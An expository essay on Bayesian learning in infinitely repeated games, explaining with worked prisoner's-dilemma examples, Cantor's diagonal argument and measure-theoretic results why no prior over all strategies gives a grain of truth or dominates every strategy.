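# Why no useful prior exists over all strategies in an infinite game

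## What does a player need from a prior over strategies?

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again, and each sees what the others did before choosing anew. Two firms that set their prices every week play such a game. A Bayesian player represents uncertainty about an opponent as a probability distribution over the ways the opponent might play, called a prior or a belief, and revises it with Bayes's rule as the game goes on. A player who wants to rule nothing out would like a prior that covers every possible way of playing, but if the game never ends, no prior allows the player to learn to predict every opponent.

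The difficulty affects one of the main arguments for Nash equilibrium, the central solution concept of game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The best-known explanation of why players in a repeated game would reach one, when they only try to do their best against an unknown opponent, is that they learn to play it. This explanation works only for players whose priors are good enough to learn from.

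### The repeated game

The simplest version of the model has two players. In each round, both players choose an action at the same time, each from a finite set, and the two actions determine each player's payoff for that round. Both players then see both actions, which economists call perfect monitoring. The game has infinitely many rounds. To keep each player's total payoff finite, the model multiplies the payoff in round n by δ^(n−1), where the discount factor δ is at least 0 and below 1. A player with δ near 1 is patient, and a player with δ = 0 cares only about the current round.

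A history is the finite record of all actions both players have taken so far. A strategy is a rule that gives a probability distribution over the player's next action for every history, including those that the player's own choices would never bring about. A strategy is pure if it never randomises. Two strategies together produce a path of play, the infinite sequence of actions in a whole game. If either strategy randomises, they produce a probability distribution over such paths.

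A player's prior is a probability distribution over the opponent's strategies, held before play begins. Suppose that it gives weight w(π) to each strategy π on some list. After a history h, let π(h) be the product of the probabilities that π assigned to the opponent's actual moves along h. Bayes's rule then gives π the new weight

w(π | h) = w(π) π(h) / Σ w(π′) π′(h),

where the sum runs over all strategies π′ on the list. The player's own moves drop out, since they tell the player nothing new about the opponent. A best response is a strategy that maximises the player's expected discounted payoff given this belief.

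### Learning about a trigger strategy

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) illustrated the model with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player either cooperates or defects. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0. In a single round, defection is dominant in the payoff sense, meaning that it earns a player more whatever the opponent does. Repetition changes this because an opponent can punish defection later.

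Their example uses a family of trigger strategies. The strategy g_t cooperates for the first t rounds and then defects forever, but it switches to permanent defection earlier if the other player defects. So g_0 always defects, while g_∞, the "grim trigger", cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

Take a player whose prior puts 1/2 on g_∞ and (1/3)^(t+1) on each g_t with t finite. The finite terms are 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, which add up to the other half. Now suppose that both players cooperate for n rounds. That rules out g_0 up to g_(n−1), each of which would have defected by then. Every strategy still in the running predicted cooperation with certainty, so the survivors keep their relative weights. The finite ones have (1/2) × 3^(−n) left between them, and the posterior probability of g_∞ is

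(1/2) / (1/2 + (1/2) × 3^(−n)) = 1 / (1 + 3^(−n)).

After three cooperative rounds this comes to 27/28. The chance of a defection in the next round is the weight on g_n divided by the total remaining weight, or 2 / (3(3^n + 1)).

| Cooperative rounds so far | Posterior on g_∞ | Forecast chance of defection next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 9/10 | 1/15 |
| 3 | 27/28 | 1/42 |
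| 5 | 243/244 | 1/366 |

Under the prior, playing g_∞ has an expected value of 2/(1 − δ), and defecting from the start (g_0) has an expected value of (3 − 2δ)/(1 − δ). No switching date in between beats both, so the best response is g_∞ when δ is above 1/2 and g_0 when δ is below 1/2. A different prior can favour an intermediate date. For example, a patient player who is nearly sure of facing g_5 will play g_4, cooperating for four rounds and defecting in the fifth, one round before the opponent would. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the best response lies in the family whatever the prior over it. Two such players can therefore each hold a belief that allows for the other's actual strategy.

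### One strategy in place of a prior

The last column of the table also defines a single randomising strategy. It defects with probability 1/3 in round 1. As long as both players have cooperated, it defects with probability 1/6 in round 2, 1/15 in round 3, 1/42 in round 4, and so on. Once anybody has defected, it defects in every later round. An opponent who follows this strategy produces each sequence of play with the same probability as an opponent who draws one of the g_t from the prior before the game and sticks to it.

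Kuhn's theorem turns this observation into a general rule. Harold Kuhn proved it for finite games in 1953, and Robert Aumann extended it to infinite ones in 1964. It requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen and done. The usual version concerns distributions over pure strategies. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, states the variant that matters here, in which the strategies inside the prior may themselves randomise. For every prior there is one strategy ζ that yields the same probabilities over paths of play, whatever strategy the other player uses. For a prior over a list, its next-move probabilities are the posterior average

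ζ(a | h) = Σ w(π | h) π(a | h).

Updating needs no separate treatment, because what ζ prescribes after a history h is already the player's updated forecast. The formula determines ζ except after histories to which the prior assigns probability zero.

By the theorem, a belief and a strategy are the same kind of mathematical object, so we can compare them directly on each run of play. The theorem also implies that very different priors can produce the same ζ. In Nachbar's example, the opponent has two actions, H and T. One player is certain that the opponent tosses a fair coin in every round. Another is certain that the opponent follows a fixed sequence of H's and T's, and has a uniform prior over all such sequences. The two players will always make identical forecasts, even though they disagree completely about what sort of opponent they face.

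### How good does the prior have to be?

The most demanding standard is a grain of truth, meaning that the prior puts positive probability on the strategy the opponent is actually using. Suppose that the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma plays g_∞ and that the player cooperates too. The successive forecast probabilities of cooperation are 2/3, 5/6, 14/15, 41/42 and so on. Their product up to any round is the prior probability that cooperation lasts that long. It never falls below 1/2, because g_∞ has prior weight 1/2 and always cooperates in this case. A product of infinitely many numbers, none above 1, can stay above a positive bound only if the numbers approach 1, so the forecasts become accurate. A weight of one in a million on g_∞ would also make them accurate eventually, but it would leave room for more early mistakes. A similar argument works against an opponent who randomises, with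 expected logarithms in place of the product.

The argument uses only an inequality. Belief ζ dominates strategy π, in the measure sense, if some constant c above 0 makes ζ's probability of every finite run of play at least c times π's. A prior weight of c on π guarantees this. Conversely, if ζ dominates π with a constant c below 1, the prior can be rewritten to put weight c on π. Subtracting c times π from ζ and rescaling the remainder gives another strategy ρ, and the prior with weight c on π and 1 − c on ρ produces exactly the forecasts of ζ. Domination is therefore a version of the grain of truth that does not depend on how the prior is written. For example, the player with the uniform prior over fixed sequences gives a coin-tossing opponent no weight, but still dominates that opponent's strategy with c = 1.

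A weaker requirement is absolute continuity, under which every event that has positive probability under the true strategies also has positive probability under the player's belief. It does not require a common constant c. For example, suppose the prior over the g_t is unchanged, but the opponent now switches to permanent defection with probability 1/10 in each round as long as both players have cooperated. The player cooperates until that happens. The prior contains only pure strategies, so it gives this opponent's strategy no weight. Under the true strategies, defection is certain to begin eventually, and it begins in round t + 1 with probability (9/10)^t × 1/10. Any event with positive probability must include at least one of these paths, and the belief gives each of them the positive probability (1/3)^(t+1), so absolute continuity holds.

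Domination fails in this example. The ratio of the believed to the true probability is 10/3 for defection in round 1 and shrinks by a factor of 10/27 with each further round of cooperation, so no constant c works, and the prior cannot be rewritten to contain a grain of truth. After three cooperative rounds, the player puts the risk of defection at 1/42 when it is really 1/10, and the forecast gets worse the longer cooperation lasts. But cooperation eventually breaks down with probability 1, and from then on the player predicts every move correctly.

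An even weaker requirement is that forecasts of the opponent's next move become accurate. Nachbar's definition requires the belief to give positive probability to every history that can actually occur. It also requires that, for any margin η above 0, the forecast probability of each action will, with probability 1, eventually stay within η of the true probability. The player doesn't have to predict how a fair coin will land, only to give each side probability one half.

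A player can learn to forecast the next move accurately without absolute continuity. Suppose the opponent plays H with a fixed probability q in every round, independently of the history, and the player has a uniform prior over q. After k H's in n rounds, the player's forecast for H is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which tends to q by the law of large numbers. The event that the share of H's converges to exactly q has true probability 1, but the player gives it probability 0 however long the game has run, because a uniform distribution gives no weight to any single number. The player therefore comes to forecast the next move about as well as someone who knows q, but never the infinite future as a whole. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) studied such differences in terms of merging, in which two probability distributions come to agree as information accumulates. Strong merging requires agreement about the entire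 future, while weak merging requires it only for the next move or any fixed number of moves.

Even a grain of truth does not guarantee that the player will identify the opponent's strategy. If the player always cooperates, then g_∞ and the strategy of always cooperating make the same moves in every round, so the player's relative odds between them never change. The player learns the path of play, but may stay wrong forever about what the opponent would have done after other moves. Those beliefs matter for choosing a best response, since whether to defect depends on what would follow.

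### From accurate forecasts to equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer proved two theorems about players who learn in this way. One concerns only prediction. If the true distribution over paths of play is absolutely continuous with respect to a player's belief, then with probability 1, for every ε above 0, the player's forecast of the whole remaining game eventually comes within ε of the truth and stays there. This means that, outside a set of paths to which both distributions give probability below ε, the true probability of any event lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the forecast probability. This definition is strict because it covers events that take infinitely many rounds to settle.

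The other theorem also assumes that every player uses a best response to their belief. If so, and if every player's belief satisfies absolute continuity, then with probability 1, for every ε above 0, play from some time on is within ε, in the same sense, of what some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game would produce. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma with trigger strategies, the players either cooperate forever or reach a round after which both defect forever. Either outcome is consistent with the theorem, and which one happens depends on the players' priors and patience.

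The assumptions about the game itself are mild. Each player has finitely many actions, discounts future payoffs, knows their own payoffs, and sees the others' actions. With more than two players, each must also treat the opponents' strategies as independent. Players don't have to know what their opponents earn or believe that their opponents are rational. They also don't have to experiment, as they do in many other models of learning.

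The argument depends almost entirely on absolute continuity, which is an odd thing to assume because it relates one player's belief to the other player's actual strategy, and that strategy is itself a best response to a belief about the first player. A modeller therefore cannot assume that the condition holds just because each player's prior looks broad. With a uniform prior over q, for example, each player may be certain that the other plays H with some fixed probability, even though neither does so if both optimise.

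This leads to the grain of truth problem, which is to find a reasonably large class of strategies, and a prior over it, such that the prior covers every member of the class and the class contains a best response to the prior. The trigger family meets both conditions, but it is tiny. According to Leike and colleagues, after adding just tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the class no longer contains a best response.

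### The class of all strategies

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) concludes that it is "usually not possible to define a useful prior" over the class of all strategies. This class "naively appears" to solve the problem with small classes, which is that some best response lies outside them, because it contains every best response to every belief. But in any nontrivial infinite game, the paper says, the class is not countable, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, can include all its members. It also has no dominant element, meaning no member that dominates every other in the measure sense.

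The sentence gives two reasons, uncountability and the lack of a dominant element, but doesn't define "useful". Uncountability limits how many strategies can receive positive weight, which threatens the grain of truth in its literal form. The lack of a dominant element is a separate and stronger objection, because a prior can dominate a strategy to which it gives no weight, as the uniform prior over fixed sequences does with the coin-tosser. Neither reason immediately settles whether a player could still forecast the next move. For example, there are uncountably many strategies that play H with a fixed probability q, and the uniform prior over q dominates none of those with q strictly between 0 and 1, yet a player who holds this prior learns to forecast them all.

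## How many strategies are there, and how many can a prior give positive probability?

Uncountability becomes a problem only when a game has no last round. To count the strategies in a finite game, suppose two players each have two actions, H and T, and play N rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4^n histories of length n, with a single empty history before play begins. A pure strategy picks an action after every history shorter than N rounds. There are 1 + 4 + … + 4^(N−1) = (4^N − 1)/3 such histories, with two choices at each, so a player has 2^((4^N−1)/3) pure strategies.

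| Rounds | Histories at which a player moves | Pure strategies | Pure strategies an opponent could tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 128 |
| 4 | 85 | about 3.9 × 10^25 | 32,768 |

The last column is smaller because it leaves out moves for histories that the strategy's own earlier moves rule out. For example, a full strategy that opens with H also includes moves for histories in which it opened with T. Without these unused moves, a strategy needs only one choice for each possible record of the opponent's moves, or 2^N − 1 choices in all.

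Both counts are finite. In the three-round game, a uniform prior gives every pure strategy a probability of 1/2,097,152, so the player has a grain of truth whichever one the opponent uses. Strategies that randomise are uncountable even in a single round, since the probability of H can be any number from 0 to 1, but this causes no problem in a finite game. A player who expects the opponent to toss a fair coin for each move gives each sequence of N moves probability 2^(−N). No strategy gives any sequence a probability above 1, so this belief dominates every strategy with c = 2^(−N).

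A game is therefore trivial here if it has finitely many rounds, or if the opponent has only one action and hence only one strategy. The player's own actions don't matter, because an opponent with two actions in an endless game has uncountably many strategies even if the player never has a choice.

### Cantor's argument

The histories of an endless game are countable. We can list them by length, starting with the empty history, then the four of length 1, then the sixteen of length 2, and every history appears somewhere on the list. A pure strategy assigns H or T to each history. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that there are uncountably many ways to do this.

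It is enough to consider strategies that ignore history and fix every move in advance. Each is an infinite sequence of H's and T's. Suppose a list s_1, s_2, s_3 and so on contains all of them. Let d be the strategy that, in each round n, plays the opposite of s_n's move in that round. If the list began as follows, d would begin T, H, T, H.

| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
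| s_1 | **H** | H | H | H |
| s_2 | T | **T** | T | T |
| s_3 | H | T | **H** | T |
| s_4 | H | H | T | **T** |
| d | T | H | T | H |

Strategy d differs from s_1 in round 1, from s_2 in round 2, and from every s_n in round n, so it is missing from the list. Adding d to the list doesn't help, because the same construction then produces another missing strategy. No list contains all the strategies that ignore history, so no list contains all strategies. Including randomising strategies doesn't make the class any larger in Cantor's sense, because each one is a countable collection of real numbers, which a single real number can encode. The full class has exactly as many members as the real line.

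Only countably many of these strategies are computable, meaning that some program can work out the next move, or its probability to any desired precision, from any history. This is because every program is a finite text, and we can list all finite texts by length and then alphabetically. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of strategies fail any reasonable standard of computability. One way to make "vast majority" exact is to choose each move in a sequence by tossing a fair coin. Each particular infinite sequence has probability 0, and only countably many sequences are computable, so the probability of drawing a computable one is also 0.

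A list of programs for exactly the computable pure strategies exists, but Cantor's construction also shows that no program can print such a list. If one could, another program could read the list and play the diagonal strategy, which would then be computable but missing from a list of all computable strategies.

### The limit on positive probabilities

Any prior can give positive probability to only countably many strategies. For each positive whole number n, at most n strategies can have probability 1/n or more, because n + 1 of them would have a total probability above 1. A strategy with positive probability w is in the nth of these finite groups once n is at least 1/w. Going through the groups in order therefore lists every strategy with positive probability.

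A prior can reach this limit by giving positive probability to every strategy in a countably infinite class, with 1/2 on the first, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. The computable strategies form a countable class, so a player can have a grain of truth against every computable opponent. Any single strategy, computable or not, has positive probability under some prior, but every prior gives probability zero to all but countably many strategies. The strategies with probability zero are as numerous as the set of all strategies.

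The same belief can be written as different priors that put weight on different strategies, as with the coin-tosser and the uniform prior over fixed sequences. Each of these priors can still give positive probability to at most countably many strategies.

### Priors over the full class

A prior over all strategies can still be defined mathematically. When the number of actions is finite, Nachbar does this in the usual way, by first assigning probabilities to simple conditions on a strategy, such as "plays H with probability above 0.7 after this history". Because there are only countably many histories, standard theorems extend these probabilities consistently to all the sets that a Bayesian needs.

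Under one such prior, the player believes that, before the game, the opponent tossed a fair coin for every possible history and wrote down the result as the move to make there. Any pattern of moves over k histories then has probability 2^(−k), which is positive, so the prior excludes no finite pattern of behaviour. Yet the player learns nothing about future moves from past ones, because each round produces a new, longer history whose coin toss is independent of the earlier ones. After watching the opponent play H a million times in a row, the player still gives H probability 1/2 in the next round.

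The player could do better by putting half the prior weight on this coin-tossing opponent and dividing the other half among the computable strategies. A player with that prior learns to predict every computable opponent, but the prior assigns probability zero to every other pure strategy. So priors over the full class of strategies exist, but their usefulness is in doubt.

### When actions or observations form a continuum

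If a player can name any price, or observe any temperature, there are uncountably many histories after a single move, and a suitable prior may not even exist. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, give an example from ultimatum bargaining. Player 1 proposes how to split a surplus by choosing any number from 0 to 1, and player 2 accepts or rejects the proposal. A pure strategy for player 2 amounts to a set A of acceptable proposals. If player 1 chooses a proposal uniformly at random, the probability of agreement should be the length of A.

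In their model, this length exists only if A is a Borel set, which is a set we can build from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Lebesgue measure also gives a length to some sets that are not Borel, but the axiom of choice implies that others have no length at all. If player 2 uses such a set, the probability of agreement is undefined, even though everyone in the example is certain of player 2's strategy.

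Allowing player 2 only Borel sets, the natural repair, is not enough, as Aumann proved in *Borel Structures for Function Spaces* (1961). When both the proposal and player 2's strategy are uncertain, the probability of agreement depends on the set of all pairs of a strategy and a proposal that lead to agreement. That set has to be measurable, meaning that it is one of the sets that are assigned probabilities. Aumann showed that it never is, however we choose the measurable sets of strategies, even if we declare every set of strategies measurable.

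In his proof, he counts the steps needed to build a Borel set from intervals, where each step forms a countable union and a complement. Some sets need more than any finite number of steps, so the count continues into the countable ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. If the set of agreeing pairs were measurable, it would have a construction of some definite length. By holding the strategy fixed and copying that construction step by step, we could build the strategy's own set A within a bound that is the same for every strategy. This is impossible, because player 2 may use any Borel set and no single countable ordinal is enough for all of them.

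There are exactly as many Borel sets as infinite sequences of H's and T's, so the number of strategies does not cause the problem. For spaces of this kind, Aumann showed that a class of strategies avoids the problem exactly when one countable bound covers all its members. Examples include any countable class, the class in which A is always open, and the class of all continuous functions from proposals in [0, 1] to responses in [0, 1]. The problem also does not arise when a strategy has to respond to only countably many situations, which is why repeated games with finitely many actions avoid it.

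A prior over all of player 2's Borel strategies can still give a definite probability that player 2 will accept any one proposal, but these probabilities may vary so irregularly between proposals that they have no average when player 1 randomises. In 1964 Aumann returned to the problem and, as Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger explain, treated a randomised strategy as a random variable. A draw from a standard source of chance, such as a uniform number between 0 and 1, selects the pure strategy. They warn that if the class of pure strategies is too large compared with the source, only "few" of them can have positive probability. The bound from 1961 also applies. If player 2's response depends measurably on the draw and the proposal together, every strategy that the draw can select must have a set A within one countable bound, so the random variable gives a workable prior but cannot cover all Borel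 strategies.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

The proof that only countably many strategies can have positive probability assumes that probabilities are real numbers. Some philosophers would give up that assumption to save a principle called regularity, under which a rational person gives probability 0 only to what they can rule out for certain. In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014), Easwaran attributes the best-known version of this idea to David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, who both proposed it in 1980. They would allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. Such numbers exist in the hyperreals, a number system Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s.

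The counting proof then fails because an infinitesimal is smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. A strategy with infinitesimal probability therefore belongs to none of the groups, and the proof puts no limit on how many such strategies there are. In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) defend a theory of infinitesimal probability that combines regularity with what they call perfect additivity, which extends the rule for adding probabilities to infinite collections of any size.

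Philosophers disagree about whether these theories work. Timothy Williamson argued that even an infinitesimal probability is too large for a fair coin landing heads forever. Let p be the probability that every toss lands heads, and q the probability that every toss from the second onwards does. Since the first toss is independent of the rest, p = q/2. Williamson held that p and q must be equal, because the two events differ only in when they start. Then p = p/2, so p is 0 even in the hyperreals. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replied that the argument is mistaken and that a basic property of shifts in such sequences fails, rather than regularity. On that view q is 2p, and the probability of an endless run of heads depends on when it starts.

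Another objection is that larger number systems only move the problem to larger sets. Alan Hájek, Kenny Easwaran and Alexander Pruss have all made this argument, which Hofweber (2014) discusses in *Cardinality Arguments*. It has little force for a repeated game with finitely many actions, because the number of strategies is fixed and a modeller can choose a number system to fit. Hájek and Easwaran's charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer. They argue that there is no way to specify which extension of the real numbers to use, a claim Pruss (2018) examines in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*.

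Suppose that all these objections have answers, and every strategy has a positive prior probability. The player still has to learn. Let the opponent play H in every round, and let the prior put ε on that strategy and 1 − ε on fair coin tosses. After t rounds of H, the posterior probability of the true strategy is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε) 2^(−t)).

| Rounds of H so far | Posterior if ε = 10^(−6) | Posterior if ε = 10^(−12) | Posterior if ε is infinitesimal |
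|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 10^(−9) | infinitesimal |
| 20 | 0.512 | 10^(−6) | infinitesimal |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.001 | infinitesimal |
| 40 | 0.999999 | 0.524 | infinitesimal |

Each round of H doubles the odds on the true strategy. If ε is a positive real number, however small, the odds become about even after about log₂(1/ε) rounds. If ε is infinitesimal, that number of rounds is infinite, so the odds are still infinitesimal after any finite number of rounds. The player's forecast of H therefore stays within an infinitesimal of 1/2 in every round of the game.

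Easwaran gives the general form of this calculation. If a hypothesis has infinitesimal probability, conditioning on evidence whose probability is not infinitesimal leaves it infinitesimal. He uses this against Lewis, who defended regularity by arguing that someone who gives a proposition probability 0 would stubbornly refuse to believe it whatever the evidence. Infinitesimal priors lead to the same stubbornness unless the evidence also had infinitesimal probability.

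Such evidence can occur in a game. Suppose the prior puts ε on "always H", ε² on "H once, then always T", and everything else on "always T". A single H in round 1 eliminates "always T", and the posterior of "always H" rises to 1/(1 + ε), which is infinitesimally close to 1. The infinitesimal weights matter here only once every hypothesis with non-infinitesimal weight has been eliminated. Under the coin-tossing prior they never matter, because no finite run of moves refutes a fair coin.

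This reserve lets a player forecast after a history of probability 0, where Bayes's formula gives no forecast. But Easwaran points out that a player can also do this without infinitesimals, by taking conditional probabilities as basic. Regularity also separates possible events of tiny probability from impossible ones. De Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran proposed ways to draw that distinction with real-valued probabilities, and Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, presents a counterexample to all of them. Even if infinitesimals are the best way to rank such events, a player needs more than a ranking to make a forecast.

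Infinitesimal probabilities can never improve next-move forecasts by more than an infinitesimal. If we round the player's forecast for each action after each history to the nearest real number, the rounded forecasts still add up to 1, so they define an ordinary strategy and, by Kuhn's theorem, an ordinary belief. A player with that belief makes the same forecasts as the original player in every round, up to an infinitesimal. So an opponent whose next moves remain unpredictable under every ordinary belief also remains unpredictable under every infinitesimal prior.

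## Why does no belief dominate every strategy?

Wyeth and colleagues write that the class of all strategies has no dominant element. They use "dominant" in the measure sense, which they say is unrelated to the payoff sense familiar from game theory.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much the two meanings differ. Against g_0, which always defects, a player earns 1 per round by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so the best response is to defect in every round. Against the grim trigger g_∞, always defecting earns 4 once and 1 per round after that, a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Always cooperating earns 3/(1 − δ), which is more whenever δ is above 1/3. With δ = 0.9, the totals are 13 and 30. So in round 1 a patient player should defect against g_0 and cooperate against g_∞, but must choose before seeing any of the opponent's moves. No strategy is best against both, so none is dominant in the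 payoff sense.

When δ = 0, always defecting is dominant in the payoff sense, but in the measure sense it dominates only itself, because a player who believes the opponent always defects gives probability 0 to every run in which the opponent cooperates. Choosing by coin toss in each of the first ten rounds and always defecting afterward is a poor way to play when δ = 0, but as a belief it dominates every strategy that always defects after round 10, with c = 2^(−10) = 1/1024. From here on, "dominate" has only the measure sense.

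### A strategy that escapes any given belief

Suppose that the opponent has two actions, H and T, and let ζ be any belief, written as a single strategy. Let π be the pure strategy that, after every history, plays the action to which ζ gives the lower probability, or H if the probabilities are equal. The proof that ζ does not dominate π takes four steps.

1. The two forecast probabilities add up to 1, so the lower one is at most 1/2.
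2. Whatever the player does, ζ's probability of π's first t moves is a product of t such numbers, so it is at most 2^(−t).
3. The strategy π gives those same moves probability 1.
4. Domination would need a constant c above 0 that is no larger than 2^(−t) for any t. Every positive c fails this test once t exceeds log₂(1/c). For example, one in a million fails at round 20.

Since ζ could be any belief, no belief dominates every strategy. If the opponent has |A| actions, the least likely one has probability at most 1/|A|, so the bound becomes |A|^(−t). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the same construction for sequence prediction and credits it to Shane Legg.

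The strategy that a belief fails to dominate can be simple. For example, a player with a uniform prior over q forecasts H with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k H's in n rounds. The first forecast is 1/2, a tie, so π plays H. The forecast for H then rises to 2/3, so π plays T, which brings the forecast back to 1/2.

| Round | π plays | Forecast probability of that move | ζ's probability of the run so far | Upper bound 2^(−t) |
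|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | T | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 3 | H | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 4 | T | 2/5 | 1/30 | 1/16 |
| 5 | H | 1/2 | 1/60 | 1/32 |
| 6 | T | 3/7 | 1/140 | 1/64 |
| 10 | T | 5/11 | 1/2772 | 1/1024 |

Along this path π alternates. The player could put half the prior weight on alternation and spread the other half as before. This new belief dominates alternation with c = 1/2, but, as in Cantor's diagonal argument, its least likely action in each round defines a new π that it does not dominate. The new π opens with T, which rules out alternation, then plays H and alternates from round 3 onwards.

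Every belief ζ fails to dominate uncountably many pure strategies. Suppose π plays the action that is less likely under ζ in each odd-numbered round and follows a fixed sequence in the even-numbered rounds. The probability of π's first t actions under ζ is at most 2^(−t/2), which falls to 0 as t grows, so ζ does not dominate π. Each of the uncountably many sequences for the even rounds gives a different such strategy.

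Absolute continuity also fails. If the opponent uses π, then with probability 1 they play the action that is less likely under the belief, or H in a tie, in every round. Under the belief, the probability of this event is at most 2^(−t) for every t, so it is 0.

This can happen even if the player considers every finite run of play possible. Leike gives an example with two biased coins. Suppose a player is certain that the opponent plays H with probability 2/3 in every round, when the real probability is 1/3. Every finite run has a positive probability under both the belief and the truth. But the player gives probability 0 to the event that the long-run share of H's is at most one half, and its true probability is 1. No finite history can settle whether that event occurs. *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* (Sandroni and Werlang, 1995) gives such events as the reason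 absolute continuity is a strong assumption in an infinitely repeated game but a harmless one in a finitely repeated game.

### Why uncountability is not enough

The proof does not count strategies, and having uncountably many of them would not by itself rule out a dominating belief. In a game of ten rounds with two actions, the coin-tossing belief dominates every strategy, including the uncountably many that randomise, with c = 1/1024. No belief can do better, because the least-likely-action argument shows that every belief gives some pure strategy's ten moves a probability of at most 1/1024. For T rounds and |A| actions, the best possible constant is |A|^(−T). This is positive for every finite T but shrinks towards 0 as T grows, so no positive constant works for a game without a last round.

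A single belief can also dominate an uncountable class in an infinite game. Suppose the class contains, for every q from 0 to 1, the strategy that plays H with probability q in round 1 and copies the player's last move from then on. The member with q = 1/2 dominates all the others with c = 1/2, because it gives each opening move at least half the probability that any other member does, and all members agree about every later move.

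These strategies are easy to cover because they overlap so much. Mutually singular strategies are the other extreme. *Singular measures* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics calls two probability distributions mutually singular if we can divide the possible outcomes into two sets so that each distribution gives probability 0 to a different set. Two different fixed sequences of moves are mutually singular. So are two coins with different biases, because the share of H's converges to a different number for each.

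No belief can dominate uncountably many mutually singular strategies. Suppose an opponent plays H with a fixed probability q in every round, and let E_q be the event that the share of H's converges to q. E_q has probability 1 under this strategy, so a belief that dominates the strategy, or just satisfies absolute continuity, must give E_q positive probability. The events E_q for different values of q are mutually exclusive, so a belief can give positive probability to only countably many of them, for the same reason that a prior can give positive probability to only countably many strategies. *Risk measures under model uncertainty* (2022) uses the same kind of argument and notes that it works for any uncountable collection of mutually singular distributions.

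Replacing the uniform prior over q with a different one would help only partly. A prior that puts positive weight on every rational q would dominate all of those strategies, but no prior satisfies absolute continuity for more than countably many values of q.

Uncountability does rule out a dominating belief for fixed sequences, because any two different sequences are mutually singular. The least-likely-action proof reaches the same conclusion without this step, and it also constructs a specific strategy that a given belief does not dominate.

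### What a single belief can cover

Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage proved a more general result in 1949. They called a class of distributions "dominated" if all its members are absolutely continuous with respect to one distribution, a looser definition that is common in statistics and requires no constant c. Cassese (2014) explains in *The Theorem of Halmos and Savage under Finite Additivity* that, by their lemma, every such class has a countable subset equivalent to the whole. An event that has probability 0 under every member of the subset then has probability 0 under every member of the class. So if any belief satisfies absolute continuity for the whole class, a weighted average of countably many members does too.

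*Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) gives a proof that starts with a distribution covering the class. Each member of the class concentrates its probability on some set of paths. For any countable selection of members, we can take the union of these sets and measure its size with the starting distribution. If we pool a sequence of selections whose unions approach the largest possible size, the pooled selection is still countable, and its union reaches that size. No other member can then give positive probability to paths outside this union, because adding that member would make the union larger still.

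In a class of mutually singular strategies, each member gives probability 0 to the paths that the others cover. The pooled selection must contain every member, so the class is countable. Cassese extends the lemma to probabilities that are only finitely additive, which interest followers of Bruno de Finetti. A player who gives up countable additivity therefore still cannot cover uncountably many mutually singular strategies.

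Whether one belief can satisfy absolute continuity for every strategy in a class depends on how much the strategies differ. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (Ryabko, 2009) shows that, for a class of distributions over sequences of observations, such a belief exists exactly when the class is separable, meaning that it has a countable subset with members arbitrarily close to every member of the class. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. The same test applies to strategies if we fix the player's moves. In the class that randomises only in round 1, the distance between two strategies is the difference between their values of q, so the strategies with rational q come arbitrarily close to all the others. Any two different fixed sequences are at distance 1, so a subset that came close to all of them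 would have to contain all of them.

Even a separable class may have no belief that dominates every member with a constant. Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma secretly draws a date t from some probability distribution and then plays the trigger strategy g_t. There are uncountably many such opponents, one for each distribution. A prior with positive weight on every g_t satisfies absolute continuity for all of them. But because its weights add up to 1, they must become arbitrarily small, so some date has weight at most 1/4, another at most 1/16, another at most 1/64, and so on. If an opponent draws these dates with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the ratios of believed to true probability are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and no positive constant c bounds them all from below. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the player still learns to forecast the whole remaining game.

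### Domination from inside and outside a class

A dominant element must belong to the class it dominates. This requirement matters a lot for smaller classes, but it excludes nothing when the class contains all strategies. By Kuhn's theorem, every belief is equivalent to a strategy, which is already in that class.

Hutter (2005) notes in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that a weighted average dominates every member that has positive weight. Any countable class therefore has a dominating belief, but that belief may lie outside the class. For example, if the class contains only "always H" and "always T", neither member dominates the other. Their average with equal weights dominates both with c = 1/2, but it is not in the class.

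| Class | Countable? | Does some belief dominate every member? | Is there a dominant element? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always H" and "always T" | Yes | Yes | No |
| All trigger strategies g_t | Yes | Yes | No |
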